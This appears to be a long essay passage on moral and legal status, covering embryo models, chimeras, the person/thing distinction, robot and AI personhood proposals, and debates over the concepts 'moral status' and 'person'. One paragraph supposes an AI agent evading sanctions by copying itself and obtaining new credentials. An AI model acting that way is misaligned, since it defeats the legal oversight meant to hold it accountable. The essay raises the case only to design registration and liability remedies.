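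Potential is also easy to remove. In 2004 the American physician William Hurlbut proposed switching off a gene needed for the placenta, then creating an embryo-like structure for stem cell research. The result could never develop into a baby, so he argued that it would not be an embryo. Critics replied that it would be a deliberately damaged embryo. The same doubt arises when someone leaves the placental cells out of an embryo model to avoid needing a licence. If a complete model would have moral status, we need a reason to think the incomplete one never had it. The best reason is probably that no complete model ever existed, so nothing has been taken away from anyone.

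### Rules without a category

A rule has to specify what it covers, but it can do this without settling what kind of thing that is. Warnock's committee could have recommended that no one keep the product of human fertilisation alive in a dish for more than 14 days. That rule would have covered the same entities, even if scientists and bishops still disagreed about what to call them. The category "pre-embryo" was therefore unnecessary for the rule, though a committee that thought every fertilised egg was a person would hardly have recommended the rule.

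Regulators can resolve many questions about chimeras by examining each animal. Lab Manager's *Report Calls for Improved Oversight on Chimeric Human-Animal Research* describes recommendations that treat animal welfare as a primary ethical issue. Inspectors can check whether a pig with human neurons is in pain, or behaves unlike other pigs, without first deciding how human it is. These checks would not be enough if a pig understood what the researchers were doing and objected. Rules about bedding and anaesthetics would not address its objection, and someone would have to decide whether the rules on consent applied. That decision would still depend on what the pig could understand, not on where its neurons came from.

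For embryo models, the revised international guidelines mainly regulate what people do with them. The ban on putting any model into a womb applies equally to blastoids and gastruloids, so nobody has to decide which of them is an embryo. But review committees can apply guidelines to one project at a time, while under a criminal law researchers need to know in advance what could send them to prison. Australia's Act still governed embryo research in the six months to the end of February 2026 (NHMRC 2026). NHMRC's committee has ruled on only a few models, and it stresses that some other gastruloids might count as embryos. A researcher with a new model can work through the official flowchart and, if still in doubt, write to the email address provided with it.

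## Persons, things and entities that fit neither

Officials who classify embryo models and chimeras work within a much older and coarser division between persons and things, which lawyers in the Western tradition commonly apply to whatever they deal with. Only persons can own property, make contracts, sue and be held liable for the damage they do. They can also buy, sell, use and usually destroy things. The law treats taking a child as kidnapping and taking a sheep as theft.

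Moral philosophers make a similar division. Kant held that persons have dignity and things have only a price, so people may use things purely as means. But something the law treats as a thing can still have moral status, and people can owe something to an animal that is not a legal person.

Writers often credit the Romans with the legal division between persons and things. Around 160 AD the jurist Gaius arranged his textbook under three headings: persons, things and actions (the procedures for enforcing claims). The legal theorist Visa Kurki, in *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations*, thinks Gaius was organising legal rules rather than classifying entities. Gaius put slaves under both persons and things, and the Latin word *persona* mainly meant a role. The strict division came some fourteen hundred years later, when the German jurist Hermann Vultejus defined a person as a human being with civil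 standing. He seems to have been the first to conclude that slaves were not persons. Some lawyers still allowed exceptions. Leibniz, who worked on a civil code for the Holy Roman Emperor, thought someone could leave a bridle to a horse in a will.

Kurki also points out that "thing" is ambiguous. If it means whatever is not a person, then numbers and quarks are things, and the word tells a lawyer almost nothing. He prefers to define a thing as something that people can own. On that definition, an entity can be both a person and a thing, or neither:

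| | Legal person | Not a legal person |
|---|---|---|
| People can own it | A company | A cow, a banana |
| People cannot own it | An adult citizen | A medieval outlaw, the number seven |

A company can own a warehouse while shareholders own the company, though some lawyers would say the shareholders own only their shares. An outlaw had lost the law's protection, but no court would have enforced his sale. The law in the American South treated slaves as property when they were sold and as persons when they were accused of a crime. Some things also have rights, at least if a right is an interest that others have a legal duty to protect. South Carolina's slave code of 1740 set a £700 penalty for wilfully murdering a slave, and cruelty laws protect animals that people own.

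### Gunkel's argument about robots

David Gunkel's 2023 book *Person, Thing, Robot* takes aim at the strict version of the division, on which everything is either a person or a thing and nothing is both. According to the publisher's description, Penguin Random House's *Person, Thing, Robot*, he considers the robot an "irreducible anomaly" in the existing scheme. His argument runs roughly as follows:

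1. Western moral and legal thought sorts entities into persons and things.
2. A social robot is not simply a thing, because people don't respond to it as they respond to a hammer.
3. Nobody can show that it is a natural person either. Philosophers disagree about which quality makes something a person, and they have no certain test for any of the candidates.
4. Legislators could make robots legal persons, but the arguments on both sides depend on speculative forecasts of what would happen next.
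5. Treating robots as both persons and things would revive the legal institution of slavery.
6. So the fault lies with the division, and people should stop trying to fit robots into it.

Gunkel wants people's response to a robot to come before any decision about what it is, an idea he takes from Levinas.

Steps 3 and 4 describe a stalemate, which does not show that both sides are wrong. In 1920 astronomers disagreed about whether the spiral nebulae lay inside our galaxy, and neither side could convince the other, but one side was right. Relying on forecasts is not a problem unique to robots, since a council also relies on them when it sets a speed limit.

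The inference to step 6 also needs an account of when a hard case counts against a scheme. Often a hard case only requires someone to decide how to classify it. In 1991 a British tribunal had to decide whether Jaffa Cakes, small sponge discs topped with orange jelly and chocolate, were cakes or biscuits, because customers paid value added tax on chocolate-covered biscuits but not on cakes. The tribunal found features of both and ruled that they were cakes. It may be silly to tax cakes and biscuits differently, but it would be just as silly if Jaffa Cakes did not exist.

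Other hard cases force people to change a classification scheme. Many European naturalists believed that all mammals gave birth to live young. After William Caldwell confirmed in 1884 that the platypus lays eggs, zoologists kept the class of mammals but had to drop that rule.

Dividing everything into persons and things causes trouble when both labels have bad results. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly a thing, but a robot that could suffer would be harder to classify. If it were a thing, its owner could torment it, and if it were a person, officials might have to register it to vote. This is a dilemma only if each label carries all its usual consequences. Dogs have long raised the same problem. In 1822 Britain's Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle, which restricted what people could do to them without making them persons. Gunkel is right that the strict division is inadequate,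 but this was already clear from the case of animals, and lawmakers coped by changing the consequences of being a thing.

Gunkel (2020) approaches the same division through politics. A European resolution had advised extending some aspects of legal personality to robots, and more than 250 scientists, engineers and other AI professionals signed a letter insisting that robots were only tools. Gunkel focuses on the belief both sides share, that everything is either a person or property. He calls this "arguably arbitrary, culturally specific, and often inattentive to significant differences". Kurki's history supports the claim that the division is culturally specific. It shows that people could do without the division, but not that they would be better off, since useful ideas can also originate in particular cultures.

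Gunkel's essay also gives a reason to think the division is less rigid than he fears. He recalls the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who broke rights down into claims, powers, privileges and immunities, and he stresses that a robot could have one right without having the rest. For example, two French lawyers have proposed that household devices such as Alexa should have a right to privacy, to protect the family's data. Giving Alexa this right would not require giving it the right to vote. If rights can be granted separately in this way, a legislature does not have to make a single choice between person and property.

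### An intermediate class

The Romans had a class between persons and things. A slave was property, but his owner could give him a separate fund, the *peculium*, to trade with. If the business failed, the fund's value capped what the owner had to pay. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests a "digital peculium" for AI agents, which are programs that act over long periods and remember what they have done. An agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover any damage it caused.

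Gunkel has two objections to borrowing from Roman slavery. First, Roman courts could punish a slave who committed a crime, but it is unclear how anyone would punish a robot. Second, he thinks nobody can separate the institution from its history, so using it again risks bringing back habits of mastery among human beings. The first objection does not affect debts, because a fund can pay a victim whether or not the robot minds losing the money. The second is harder to assess because it is a prediction, and people might talk about robots in a slave-owner's language without treating their neighbours any worse. Dropping the Latin word and calling the fund insurance would probably remove some of the risk.

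A further danger is that the law may give an entity the parts of personhood that are useful to other people and withhold the rest, as Roman law did with slaves. A slave could do business and a court could have him flogged, but everything he earned legally belonged to his owner. Children are also in an intermediate position, but they have more protections than duties. A six-year-old can inherit a house and has strong legal protection, yet few courts would hold her to a contract. An intermediate class is therefore not oppressive in itself, but it becomes oppressive when its members have duties without protections and can suffer from the arrangement. An AI agent that feels nothing would not be harmed by having a slave's legal status. But if legislators created such a class and evidence of feeling emerged later, many businesses would by then depend on the arrangement.

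### Four legal responses

In 1990 Germany added a section to its Civil Code declaring that animals are not things. The same section applies the rules about things to animals unless another provision overrides them, so Germans can still buy, sell and own dogs. Kurki concludes that the new label was a message about the moral value of animals and did not purport to change their treatment. He quotes Saskia Stucki, who said of a similar change in Switzerland that animals are "not treated as things but like things".

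This is a little harsh on the German reform as a whole. The same legislation allowed the owner of an injured animal to recover vet's bills well above the animal's market value. A driver who runs over an old mongrel may therefore have to pay for an expensive operation, though he would not have to pay as much to repair a bicycle of the same value. But the dog's owner benefits from the rule about bills, which Germany could have passed while still classifying dogs as things.

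In New York, by contrast, a case depended entirely on how an animal was classified. Happy, an Asian elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo since the 1970s. She was known for touching a mark on her head that she could see only in a mirror, which many researchers consider a sign of self-awareness. The Nonhuman Rights Project applied for habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court examines whether someone's detention is lawful, and asked for her to be moved to a sanctuary. In June 2022 the state's highest court refused, by five votes to two.

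The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve compassion, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. They also feared that a ruling for Happy would invite similar claims about pets and farm animals. In dissent, Judge Rowan Wilson pointed out that courts had used habeas corpus for enslaved people when the law denied them most other rights. In January 2025, Colorado's Supreme Court followed the majority's approach in a case about five elephants at a Colorado Springs zoo.

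New Zealand's Whanganui River Act of 2017 made the river a legal person and settled a dispute that local Māori had pursued for more than a century. It recognises the river as Te Awa Tupua, a living and indivisible whole, whom local Māori regard as an ancestor. As Leibo and colleagues explain, the Act contains no claim that the river is conscious. Two people, one chosen by the government and one by the Māori groups with interests in the river, speak on its behalf. The Act also transferred the government's parts of the riverbed to the river, so Te Awa Tupua now owns land that most people would consider part of it.

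New Zealand law treats a river as a person even though it cannot suffer, while an elephant, which can, is not a person in New York. If legal personhood recorded moral status, at least one of these results would be a mistake. Sakr (2025), in *Not all persons are persons, yet some non-persons are persons*, avoids this conclusion by separating moral personhood from legal personhood. On his account, legal personhood is a tool for distributing responsibility and giving entities standing in court, and ships and charities can have it without having any dignity. Kurki makes the same point about companies, whose founders want them to own property separately and are not claiming that the business matters for its own sake.

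The separation works well for companies but less well for the Whanganui. Leibo and colleagues describe the river's personhood as a pragmatic choice that helped two legal traditions to work together, and many people in the government probably saw it that way. But people who regard the river as an ancestor thought they had duties to it long before 2017, and for them Parliament was acknowledging a status rather than inventing a useful one. The same Act can do both, but it gives no reason to think that the river has interests, which DeGrazia's analysis requires for moral status.

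Kurki responds by treating legal personhood as a cluster of separate but connected "incidents", such as being able to own property, make contracts or bear criminal responsibility. This makes intermediate proposals easier to understand. The law professor David Favre would keep animals as "living property" but give them eight rights, including rights not to be harmed, to have living space and to own property. Tomasz Pietrzykowski would make animals "non-personal subjects of law", with a right to have their interests considered. Kurki thinks many Western countries already come quite close to treating them this way.

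On this approach, New York's judges could have given Happy one incident, a hearing about her confinement, while the zoo still owned her and without deciding whether she could have others, such as the power to sign a lease. The majority's worry about farm animals would remain, because the right to challenge confinement would by itself alarm pig farmers. But the argument would then be about how confinement affects different animals, on which there is evidence, rather than about the meaning of "person".

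A list of the incidents of legal personhood does not determine which entities should have which incidents. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) separates the reasons people might have for giving legal personhood to an AI. In one context, the issue is whether the AI has ultimate value, and so deserves some of the protections that human children have, while in another it is whether the AI could be liable for its actions. A reason for the protections cannot establish the liability, or the reverse. Separating the incidents does not prevent injustice either, since American slaveholders held slaves criminally responsible while denying them nearly every other incident of personhood.

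### What children thought of Robovie

Ordinary people may already classify some robots in a way that the strict division does not allow. In 2012 the psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues published a study of 90 children, 30 each aged nine, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that chatted and played a guessing game. Researchers in another room controlled much of what it did. An experimenter then interrupted the game and put Robovie in a closet, although it said that this was unfair and that it was scared of being alone in the dark. Afterwards an interviewer asked the child about what had happened.

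Most of the children thought Robovie was intelligent (79%) and had feelings (60%), and 54% said it was not all right to put it in the closet. But most also thought people could buy and sell Robovie, and most did not think it should vote or be paid for its work. The 15-year-olds credited it with less than the younger children did, but more than half still saw it as a social being with a mind and some moral claims.

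Kahn and his colleagues suggest that people are forming a new ontological category for social robots. They compare it to the colour orange. Someone looking at something orange sees a single colour, not a mixture of red and yellow, and a child may likewise see a social robot as one kind of thing, not as part person and part object.

The children's answers are hard to fit into two exclusive classes, but they need not amount to a new one. Most people would say that a dog has feelings, that it is wrong to frighten it, and that its owner can sell it and does not have to pay it. So the children may have thought of Robovie as they already thought of pets, though it could talk. They may also have believed what it told them. A robot that pleads in fluent sentences, controlled by a human operator, gives a nine-year-old some reason to think that it has a mind.

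Better evidence for the hypothesis would come from what people infer about unfamiliar robots. If children learned something surprising about Robovie and then expected it of other social robots, but not of people, pets or toasters, this would suggest that they had a separate category for social robots. In the survey of 26 entities, participants judged AIs as a group to differ from other kinds, which is consistent with their having such a category. But people also think of birds as a distinct kind, and nobody thinks birds threaten the division between persons and things.

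Whatever category the children were using, their answers show how easily a class between persons and things can form. If they were right about Robovie's feelings, owning it and making it work without pay would be much like the arrangement Gunkel warns about.

### Classifying current AI systems

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want to avoid the debate about what AI systems are. They define personhood as a bundle of obligations that an entity and society have to each other. A community can put together a different bundle for each purpose. They add that the entity must be "addressable", meaning people can identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences.

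Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later it does some damage, and there is nobody to sue. Maritime law has dealt with a similar problem. When a ship causes serious harm and its owner hides behind companies in other countries, a court can arrest the ship itself and, if nobody comes forward to pay, order its sale. The court does not have to believe that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues think courts could treat the ownerless agent the same way and take away its capital or its right to operate.

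They sketch possible bundles of rights and duties. A "Chartered Autonomous Entity" would have rights to continue existing, own property and make contracts. In return, it would have to keep to its mandate, be transparent, avoid harming the wider system and maintain itself. A temporary version would lack the right to continue existing and have a duty to delete itself under specified conditions.

They recognise that an agent under sanction might copy itself and obtain new credentials, whereas a human fraudster cannot easily acquire a new face and new relatives. They therefore propose registration, with either a stake that the agent forfeits if it breaks the rules or supervisors who share the blame. This might prove hard to enforce, but enforcement is a problem suited to lawyers, and working on it is better than asking whether the agent is really a person.

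The approach is less convincing about protection. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that has spent decades consulting a "generative ghost", an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages. The family would object to its deletion, even if someone proved that it felt no pain. That seems right, but the obligation is to the family, and the ghost has only what Müller calls derived moral status. The example therefore doesn't show that suffering is irrelevant to what we owe the ghost itself. Leibo and colleagues like to ask whether a supposed difference matters in practice, and an AI's ability to suffer would matter a great deal to the AI, even if nobody else noticed.

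Leibo and colleagues also adopt the principle that any theory which "declares most people to be irrational or immoral is untenable". A society that accepts slavery is a problem for this principle, as it is for the strong performative view, although they do allow people to criticise one set of norms using another.

Some American states have denied AI legal personhood by statute. Idaho ruled it out in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah prohibited its government bodies and courts from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. All three also excluded animals and parts of the natural environment. Utah's list includes bodies of water and plants, so a river there could not gain the legal personhood that the Whanganui has. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient" for all purposes of state law, as well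 as denying them personhood and the ability to marry or own property.

A legislature can decide which entities are legal persons, but it can't make an entity sentient or nonsentient by passing a law. A more charitable reading of the Ohio bill is that it only instructs judges how to treat AI systems, without trying to settle whether they are sentient. Its sponsors reasonably want human beings to remain responsible for what AI does, but a ban on personhood and clear liability rules could achieve this without the word "nonsentient". That word would also oblige judges to ignore any later evidence of sentience, whereas the British Act on animal sentience lets ministers add new invertebrates as the evidence improves.

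Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has taken a third course. In January 2026 it published a document it calls a constitution, which sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. The document describes Claude as a novel kind of entity that need not model its understanding of itself on humans or science-fiction robots, and says that its moral status is deeply uncertain. This is more candid than a declaration either way, but "novel entity" is an ontological category with no moral category attached. Unlike "person" or "mere tool", it doesn't indicate even roughly how to treat Claude. Anthropic's opinion is also weak evidence, since a company may gain from customers who find its product remarkable and would lose if it turned out to owe the product anything.

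Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza proposed in 2015 that designers should avoid creating AIs whose moral status is unclear, and should make AIs that provoke reactions in users that fit the status the AIs have. People who treat a machine as a moral equal when it feels nothing may sacrifice human interests for an object, while treating machines as objects when they have moral status may wrong them on a huge scale. Robert and Baylis's argument about chimeras also ended with a reason not to create puzzling beings, but that reason was to protect existing categories. Schwitzgebel and Garza have a much better reason, which is to avoid what mistakes would do to people and to the machines.

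The advice is difficult to follow because people disagree about which cases are unclear. A designer who is certain that no computer can be conscious would think she was already complying. For anyone less certain, the systems that companies now sell might already be unclear cases. By its own description, Anthropic has already made the kind of entity that Schwitzgebel and Garza thought designers should avoid.

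### A distraction from people?

Critics of robot rights think most of this discussion addresses the wrong problem. Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, call debates in robot ethics "First World philosophical musings" at best, with little connection to what happens to people. In their Noema essay, *A Misdirected Application Of AI Ethics*, they complain that the debate draws moral philosophers' attention away from the oppressive use of AI against vulnerable groups.

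Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that machines are not the kinds of things to which anyone can grant or deny rights. This is hard to maintain as a claim about law, since New Zealand has granted rights to a river. As a claim about morality, it may well be true of today's machines, but it still classifies them. Birhane and colleagues defend it with theories that tie the mind to a living body and its situation. Their opponents dispute those theories, so Birhane and colleagues have to take some part in the debate about what machines are.

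They also argue that limits on machines should be central to AI ethics, because machines already harm the most marginalised people. Between 2015 and 2019, for example, an automated scheme in Australia demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients who did not owe the money. OpenGlobalRights' *The flawed case against more-than-human rights* replies that critics of robot rights often say nothing against rights for animals or nature, and that it is wiser to prepare for an uncertain future. The first point questions the critics' consistency, and they could answer that animals can suffer. Neither side shows whether attention to robots reduces attention to people. The welfare recipients needed lawyers, journalists and a change of policy, and it is not obvious that philosophers who write about robots would otherwise have supplied these.

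Their legal objection is the most serious, and it does not depend on anyone's attention. Birhane and colleagues think robot rights are best compared to corporate rights, which in their view have mainly strengthened the power of capital over workers, consumers and voters. They fear that robot rights would shield the companies behind AI from legal accountability. The Roman fund shows how this could happen. Suppose a delivery robot with a fund of £50,000 injures a pedestrian whose care will cost £500,000. If the fund caps the owner's liability, as it did in Rome, the pedestrian has to find the other £450,000 while the company keeps its profits.

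Leibo and colleagues intend the fund to make sure money is available for victims, but legislators could require a fund without capping what the owner owes. They could also require enough insurance to cover a serious injury. Many countries already require such insurance for cars without making cars legal persons.

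## Dropping, revising or keeping the categories

Some philosophers would drop the category of "person", or even "moral status", and ask directly what people owe to a particular being and why. Others would revise the categories so that they do less harm, and still others would keep them because equal rights seem to depend on them. The choice has practical consequences in hospitals, where ethics committees advise on patients who may have no awareness.

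### Doing without "moral status"

Benjamin Sachs argued in *The Status of Moral Status* (2011) that people should stop using the term "moral status" because other words would be clearer, whichever of three things they mean by it. They may use "dogs have moral status" only to sum up other claims, such as that dogs can suffer and that people therefore have reason not to hurt them. Or they may mean that moral status is an additional fact about dogs, but then it is hard to see what it adds, since a dog's pain already seems to be reason enough not to kick it. Or they may be expressing an attitude, such as concern for dogs, in which case they could say that they care about dogs.

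DeGrazia and Millum concede a good deal of this in *Moral Status*. They accept that they could say everything they want to say about moral status in terms of interests and obligations. They keep the term because it is convenient and because it captures the idea that a being matters in itself, apart from its usefulness to anyone else. They don't want to talk only about rights, because they think some sentient animals have moral status without having rights. Clarke and Savulescu mention that the term can also connect a being's capacities with what people owe it. But "dogs can suffer, so don't kick them" already makes that connection without the term. "Moral status" seems to be useful as a summary, much as "profit" is to an accountant. The word saves her from listing every receipt and expense, but she would be confused if she counted the profit as another receipt.

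*Why the Concept of Moral Status Should be Abandoned* (Horta 2017) argues that the term also distorts people's judgement. Horta considers it trivial and confusing if it just means that one's interests count equally with others' similar interests, and an arbitrary test of whose pain matters if it means having an interest in staying alive. People most often use it to claim that human interests count for more than equally strong animal interests, which Horta thinks has implausible results.

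People usually say that humans matter more than animals because human cognitive capacities are especially valuable. Horta argues that if these capacities are valuable enough to justify that, using them should take priority over our own well-being. On that view, someone with a toothache and a free hour should spend it on a logic puzzle instead of going to the dentist.

Another result is what Horta calls a status monster. Suppose a being had such remarkable capacities that its interests counted a trillion times as much as a human being's, and it had a mild headache a hundredth as bad as a migraine. The headache would have the moral weight of ten billion human migraines, so curing it would take priority over curing a migraine in every person on Earth. This is stranger than Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gets far more pleasure than anyone else out of whatever people give it, because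 the status monster's headache feels no worse than a human's mild headache.

A defender of unequal status could set an upper limit on it. McMahan's supra-persons, for example, matter somewhat more than we do without outweighing everyone. But the defender would need a reason for the limit, and calling it "full moral status" doesn't provide one.

Even if Horta and Sachs are right about the term, people would still have to sort entities. As Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer point out in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, someone can stop talking about moral status and still believe that people have obligations only to beings with enough of some property, in which case she has to say how much is enough. People also disagree about which entities have interests. DeGrazia and Millum think that only sentient beings do, because nothing can go well or badly for a being that feels nothing.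 Gwen Bradford thinks that a conscious, rational robot without feelings could have interests, since it would have plans that people could frustrate. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that an autonomous being could have moral standing even if it had no welfare, so on his view a list of the beings with a welfare would leave out some that could have moral standing.

Asking about interests still has one advantage, because each interest can be judged separately. Someone can conclude that a dog has an interest in not being burned but none in voting, much as Kurki can grant an elephant one incident of legal personhood without the others. A mistake about one interest then does less damage than a mistake about whether the dog counts at all.

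### The end of personhood

"Person" has attracted more criticism than "moral status", partly because bioethicists have used it to make decisions about patients. In 1973 Mary Anne Warren argued that a fetus is not a person and therefore lacks full moral rights. Others made similar arguments about patients in a vegetative state and about babies born without most of their brains. In *The End of Personhood*, Blumenthal-Barby (2023) urges bioethicists to stop arguing from personhood and instead ask how they ought to treat a being and why, using concepts such as interests, sentience and respect.

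In *Prospects for Engineering Personhood*, Kramer identifies three complaints about the concept of personhood in her paper. The first is that arguments from personhood beg the question, because they start from a healthy adult and give others moral status only as far as they resemble one. The second is that people have used the concept to deny moral status to beings that have it. The third is that it doesn't fit many of the entities that bioethicists now have to discuss, such as brain organoids and chimeras, very well.

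The complaint about begging the question is fair when an argument relies only on resemblance to healthy adults. A philosopher can avoid it by arguing separately that one feature of those adults, such as the ability to suffer, matters wherever it occurs, but then she no longer needs the word "person".

Blumenthal-Barby also has a practical reason for dropping the category of personhood. When she and her colleagues studied patients with disorders of consciousness, they found that questions about personhood puzzled and offended people. She quotes the philosopher Hilde Lindemann, whose sister Carla died at 18 months. Lindemann writes that if anyone had asked her family whether Carla was a person, they would have pitied the questioner for being a philosopher and said "Of course." A question can be proper even if it offends, since doctors have to ask grieving relatives about organ donation. But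 a doctor has no reason to cause offence by asking about personhood if she can find out everything she needs by asking what the patient feels and what he would have wanted.

The paper drew about 25 published replies, some of them friendly. In *The End of Personification*, van Till and Bunnik (2024) extend her argument to brain organoids and criticise how scientists describe them to the public. They think such descriptions commit the mereological fallacy, crediting a part with something only the whole can do, such as saying that the visual cortex sees when it is the person who sees. *Time for Bioethics to End Talk of Personhood* accepts her conclusion only for the philosophers' sense of "person", which would leave everyone else free to call Carla a person.

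Matthews (2024), in *Personhood, Dementia, and Bioethics*, thinks that doctors should be tactful at the bedside but that bioethicists should keep the concept of personhood for law and policy. He gives the example of a woman who can no longer manage her affairs because of Alzheimer's disease. A court may appoint a guardian for her, and to do so it needs a standard of competence that draws on the capacities philosophers associate with persons, but nobody has to tell her family that she has stopped being a person.

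Matthews also worries about what the public will believe if bioethicists fall silent. Many people already think that a diagnosis of dementia means the loss of the person, and speak of a "living death". But the disease usually lasts eight to ten years, and most people who have it keep many of the relevant capacities well into that time. He thinks bioethicists should keep pointing this out.

Doctors and courts should recognize the abilities someone still has, but they can do so without the word "person". A doctor can tell a man's children that he still enjoys their visits, remembers his wedding and has opinions about his dinner. This is more informative than telling them he is still a person, and it doesn't imply that he will stop being one if he later loses these abilities. A court needs to know only whether a woman can understand a bank statement or a medical decision. Blumenthal-Barby leaves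 open whether lawyers and political philosophers need the concept of a person, so her disagreement with Matthews is smaller than her title suggests.

### Redesigning "person"

Revisers think a bad concept may be worth repairing. Their usual model is a 2000 paper by the philosopher Sally Haslanger. She asked what we want concepts of gender and race for, rather than how people already use the words "woman" and "Black". She answered that the concepts should help people fight injustice, and she designed her definitions for that purpose. Roughly, she defined a woman as someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that people take as signs of a female's role in reproduction. On this definition, if that subordination ended, there would no longer be any women, and Haslanger accepted this.

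Kramer proposes to do the same for "person". He thinks the concept is a valuable shortcut because nurses and doctors already have too much to think about, and asking whether someone is a person is easier than asking four or five questions. As a first attempt, he suggests that a person is "a sentient being whose interests command respect". The definition mentions neither species nor intelligence, and he says it would cover chimeras, people with cognitive disabilities and patients in a persistent vegetative state.

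The definition probably would not do this. If doctors are right that a patient in a vegetative state feels nothing, he is not sentient and so is not a person. The second half of the definition also causes trouble. If every sentient being's interests command some respect, then a laboratory mouse is a person, and a nurse who learns that her patient is a person has learned only that he can feel. If "respect" means something stronger, such as the rights we give to human beings, she must find out who deserves those rights before she can apply the word, which is what she wanted the word to tell her.

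A better definition might avoid these problems, but someone would have to choose it. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors should treat patients as dead if they were in an irreversible coma with no detectable brain activity, even while a ventilator kept their hearts beating. The committee said openly that such patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and that the old criteria made it harder to obtain organs for transplants. Most countries have since adopted some version of the proposal. There are good arguments for it, but the patients could not take part in the decision, and hospitals and people waiting for organs stood to gain.

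Katharine Jenkins, whose account of ontic injustice covers wives and slaves, objected that Haslanger's definition of "woman" would leave out some trans women, and she proposed a second concept of gender based on identity. Trans women could join that argument themselves, whereas a pig or an unconscious man cannot object to an unfair definition of "person".

One remedy is to ask people who might end up in the same position. Any healthy adult could have a cardiac arrest next year, so she has a reason to choose a definition she would want doctors to apply to her. This helps with patients who were once able to choose, but no voter will ever become a pig or a person who has been profoundly disabled since birth. Legislators could appoint someone to speak for them, as New Zealand did for the Whanganui River. But the pig's representative would have to study pigs to learn what is good for them. She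 would also need a reason to think that a pig's good matters before the new definition came into force. Revisers therefore have to answer the same questions about interests that Blumenthal-Barby wants people to ask directly.

Bioethicists also have no special authority over the word "person", which millions of other people use. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that, in much African thought, people become persons gradually, by taking on responsibilities in a community. Someone who grew up with that idea can praise a neighbour's character by calling him "more of a person" than his brother. A hospital could define "person" for its own paperwork without changing this usage, but it would have to expect misunderstandings when its doctors spoke to families.

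### A firm line for equal rights

The best argument for keeping a category with a definite boundary is that equality seems to need one. If people mattered more the better they could reason, a brilliant lawyer's broken leg would matter more than her slower brother's. John Rawls compared persons to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are closer to the edge. Similarly, he thought, everyone with at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of a good life is owed equal justice.

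A practical argument for keeping the category "human" is that officials are bad at measuring minds, and worse when they benefit from the result. Doctors could sterilise Carrie Buck because Virginia's law made a woman's rights depend on their opinion of her intelligence. A rule that gives every human being the same basic rights prevents officials from making those rights depend on such judgments.

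Floris and Timmer think that any such boundary is arbitrary. If full moral status requires autonomy of at least degree 5 on some scale, nobody can say why a being at 5 should have it and a being at 4.9 should not. Many philosophers reply that the boundary is merely vague, like the right age for voting. Three is clearly too young and 30 too old, so a legislature can choose an age in between. Floris and Timmer answer that the edges of the vague region are just as hard to justify. They also think that vagueness is tolerable only when little depends on it, as when parents tell a child to play outside until it gets dark. More depends on moral status, because it affects whom people may kill.

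Chemists can explain why water freezes at 0°C under normal pressure, but no law of nature explains why full moral status should begin at a particular level of autonomy. Shelly Kagan tries to avoid this problem by saying that any amount of autonomy gives a being some standing, and that more autonomy gives it stronger rights. This makes human beings unequal. A philosopher could restore equality by giving every being with any autonomy the same status. But then a creature imagined by Richard Arneson, which makes only three decisions in its life, one every ten years and each to have lunch, would be our equal.

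Floris and Timmer conclude that theories of moral status need thresholds and that the thresholds are bound to be arbitrary. Their solution, the moderate discontinuity view, is to let less depend on them:

1. Crossing the threshold makes only a moderate difference to the moral status of beings close to it.
2. If two beings on opposite sides differ greatly in moral status, the reason must be that they are far from the threshold.

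They illustrate this with a mouse, a dolphin, a three-year-old child and an adult. In the table below, the threshold is at degree 5, and a being's score shows how much its interests weigh. They give the degrees for the dolphin, child and adult, and the scores of 4 for the dolphin and 10 for the child on the view with a large jump. The other numbers are illustrative.

| | Degree of the property | Large jump, equality above | Moderate jump, equality above | Moderate jump, inequality above |
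|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dolphin | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Child of three | 6 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Adult | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |

With a large jump, the child's interests count 2.5 times as much as the dolphin's, though the two are only two degrees apart. Nobody can explain why the threshold should be at 5, and if it were at 7, the child would fall below it and lose most of her advantage. With a moderate jump and equality above the threshold, the child and the adult each count 1.75 times as much as the dolphin. The adult keeps his original 2.5-fold advantage over the dolphin only in the last column, where he also counts about 1.4 times as much as the child.

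Many philosophers want to say both that all persons are equal and that persons are far superior to animals. According to Floris and Timmer, there is no principled way to combine these claims. They keep the first and give up the second. On their view, a human interest would still outweigh a dolphin's comparable interest, but people could not justify harming dolphins for entertainment or for a modest improvement in medicine.

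The argument is strong against anyone who bases equality on a property that comes in degrees. It is less effective against Crary, who thinks that simply being human matters, although she still needs to explain to sceptics why it does. Floris and Timmer also allow that consciousness might appear all at once when the right parts of a brain work together. If so, a theory that gives every conscious being the same status might have a non-arbitrary boundary, but that boundary would include the dolphin and probably the mouse.

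A defender of equal rights can also reply that laws often attach large consequences to lines that legislators could have drawn elsewhere. A person may be liable to prison for something she does the day after a birthday but not for the same act the day before. Courts need some line, and officials who judged maturity case by case would make worse mistakes. Floris and Timmer are right that a convention like this can't show how much anyone matters, since conventions have also protected prejudice. But it may still be the best way to protect people. A society could believe that moral importance varies gradually, give every human being the same basic rights because it doesn't trust anyone to measure the differences, and protect dolphins much better than it does now. Some people will find this defence too weak because it makes equality a rule for institutions, while they think the child and the adult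 are equals whatever rule would work best.

### A patient with no detectable awareness

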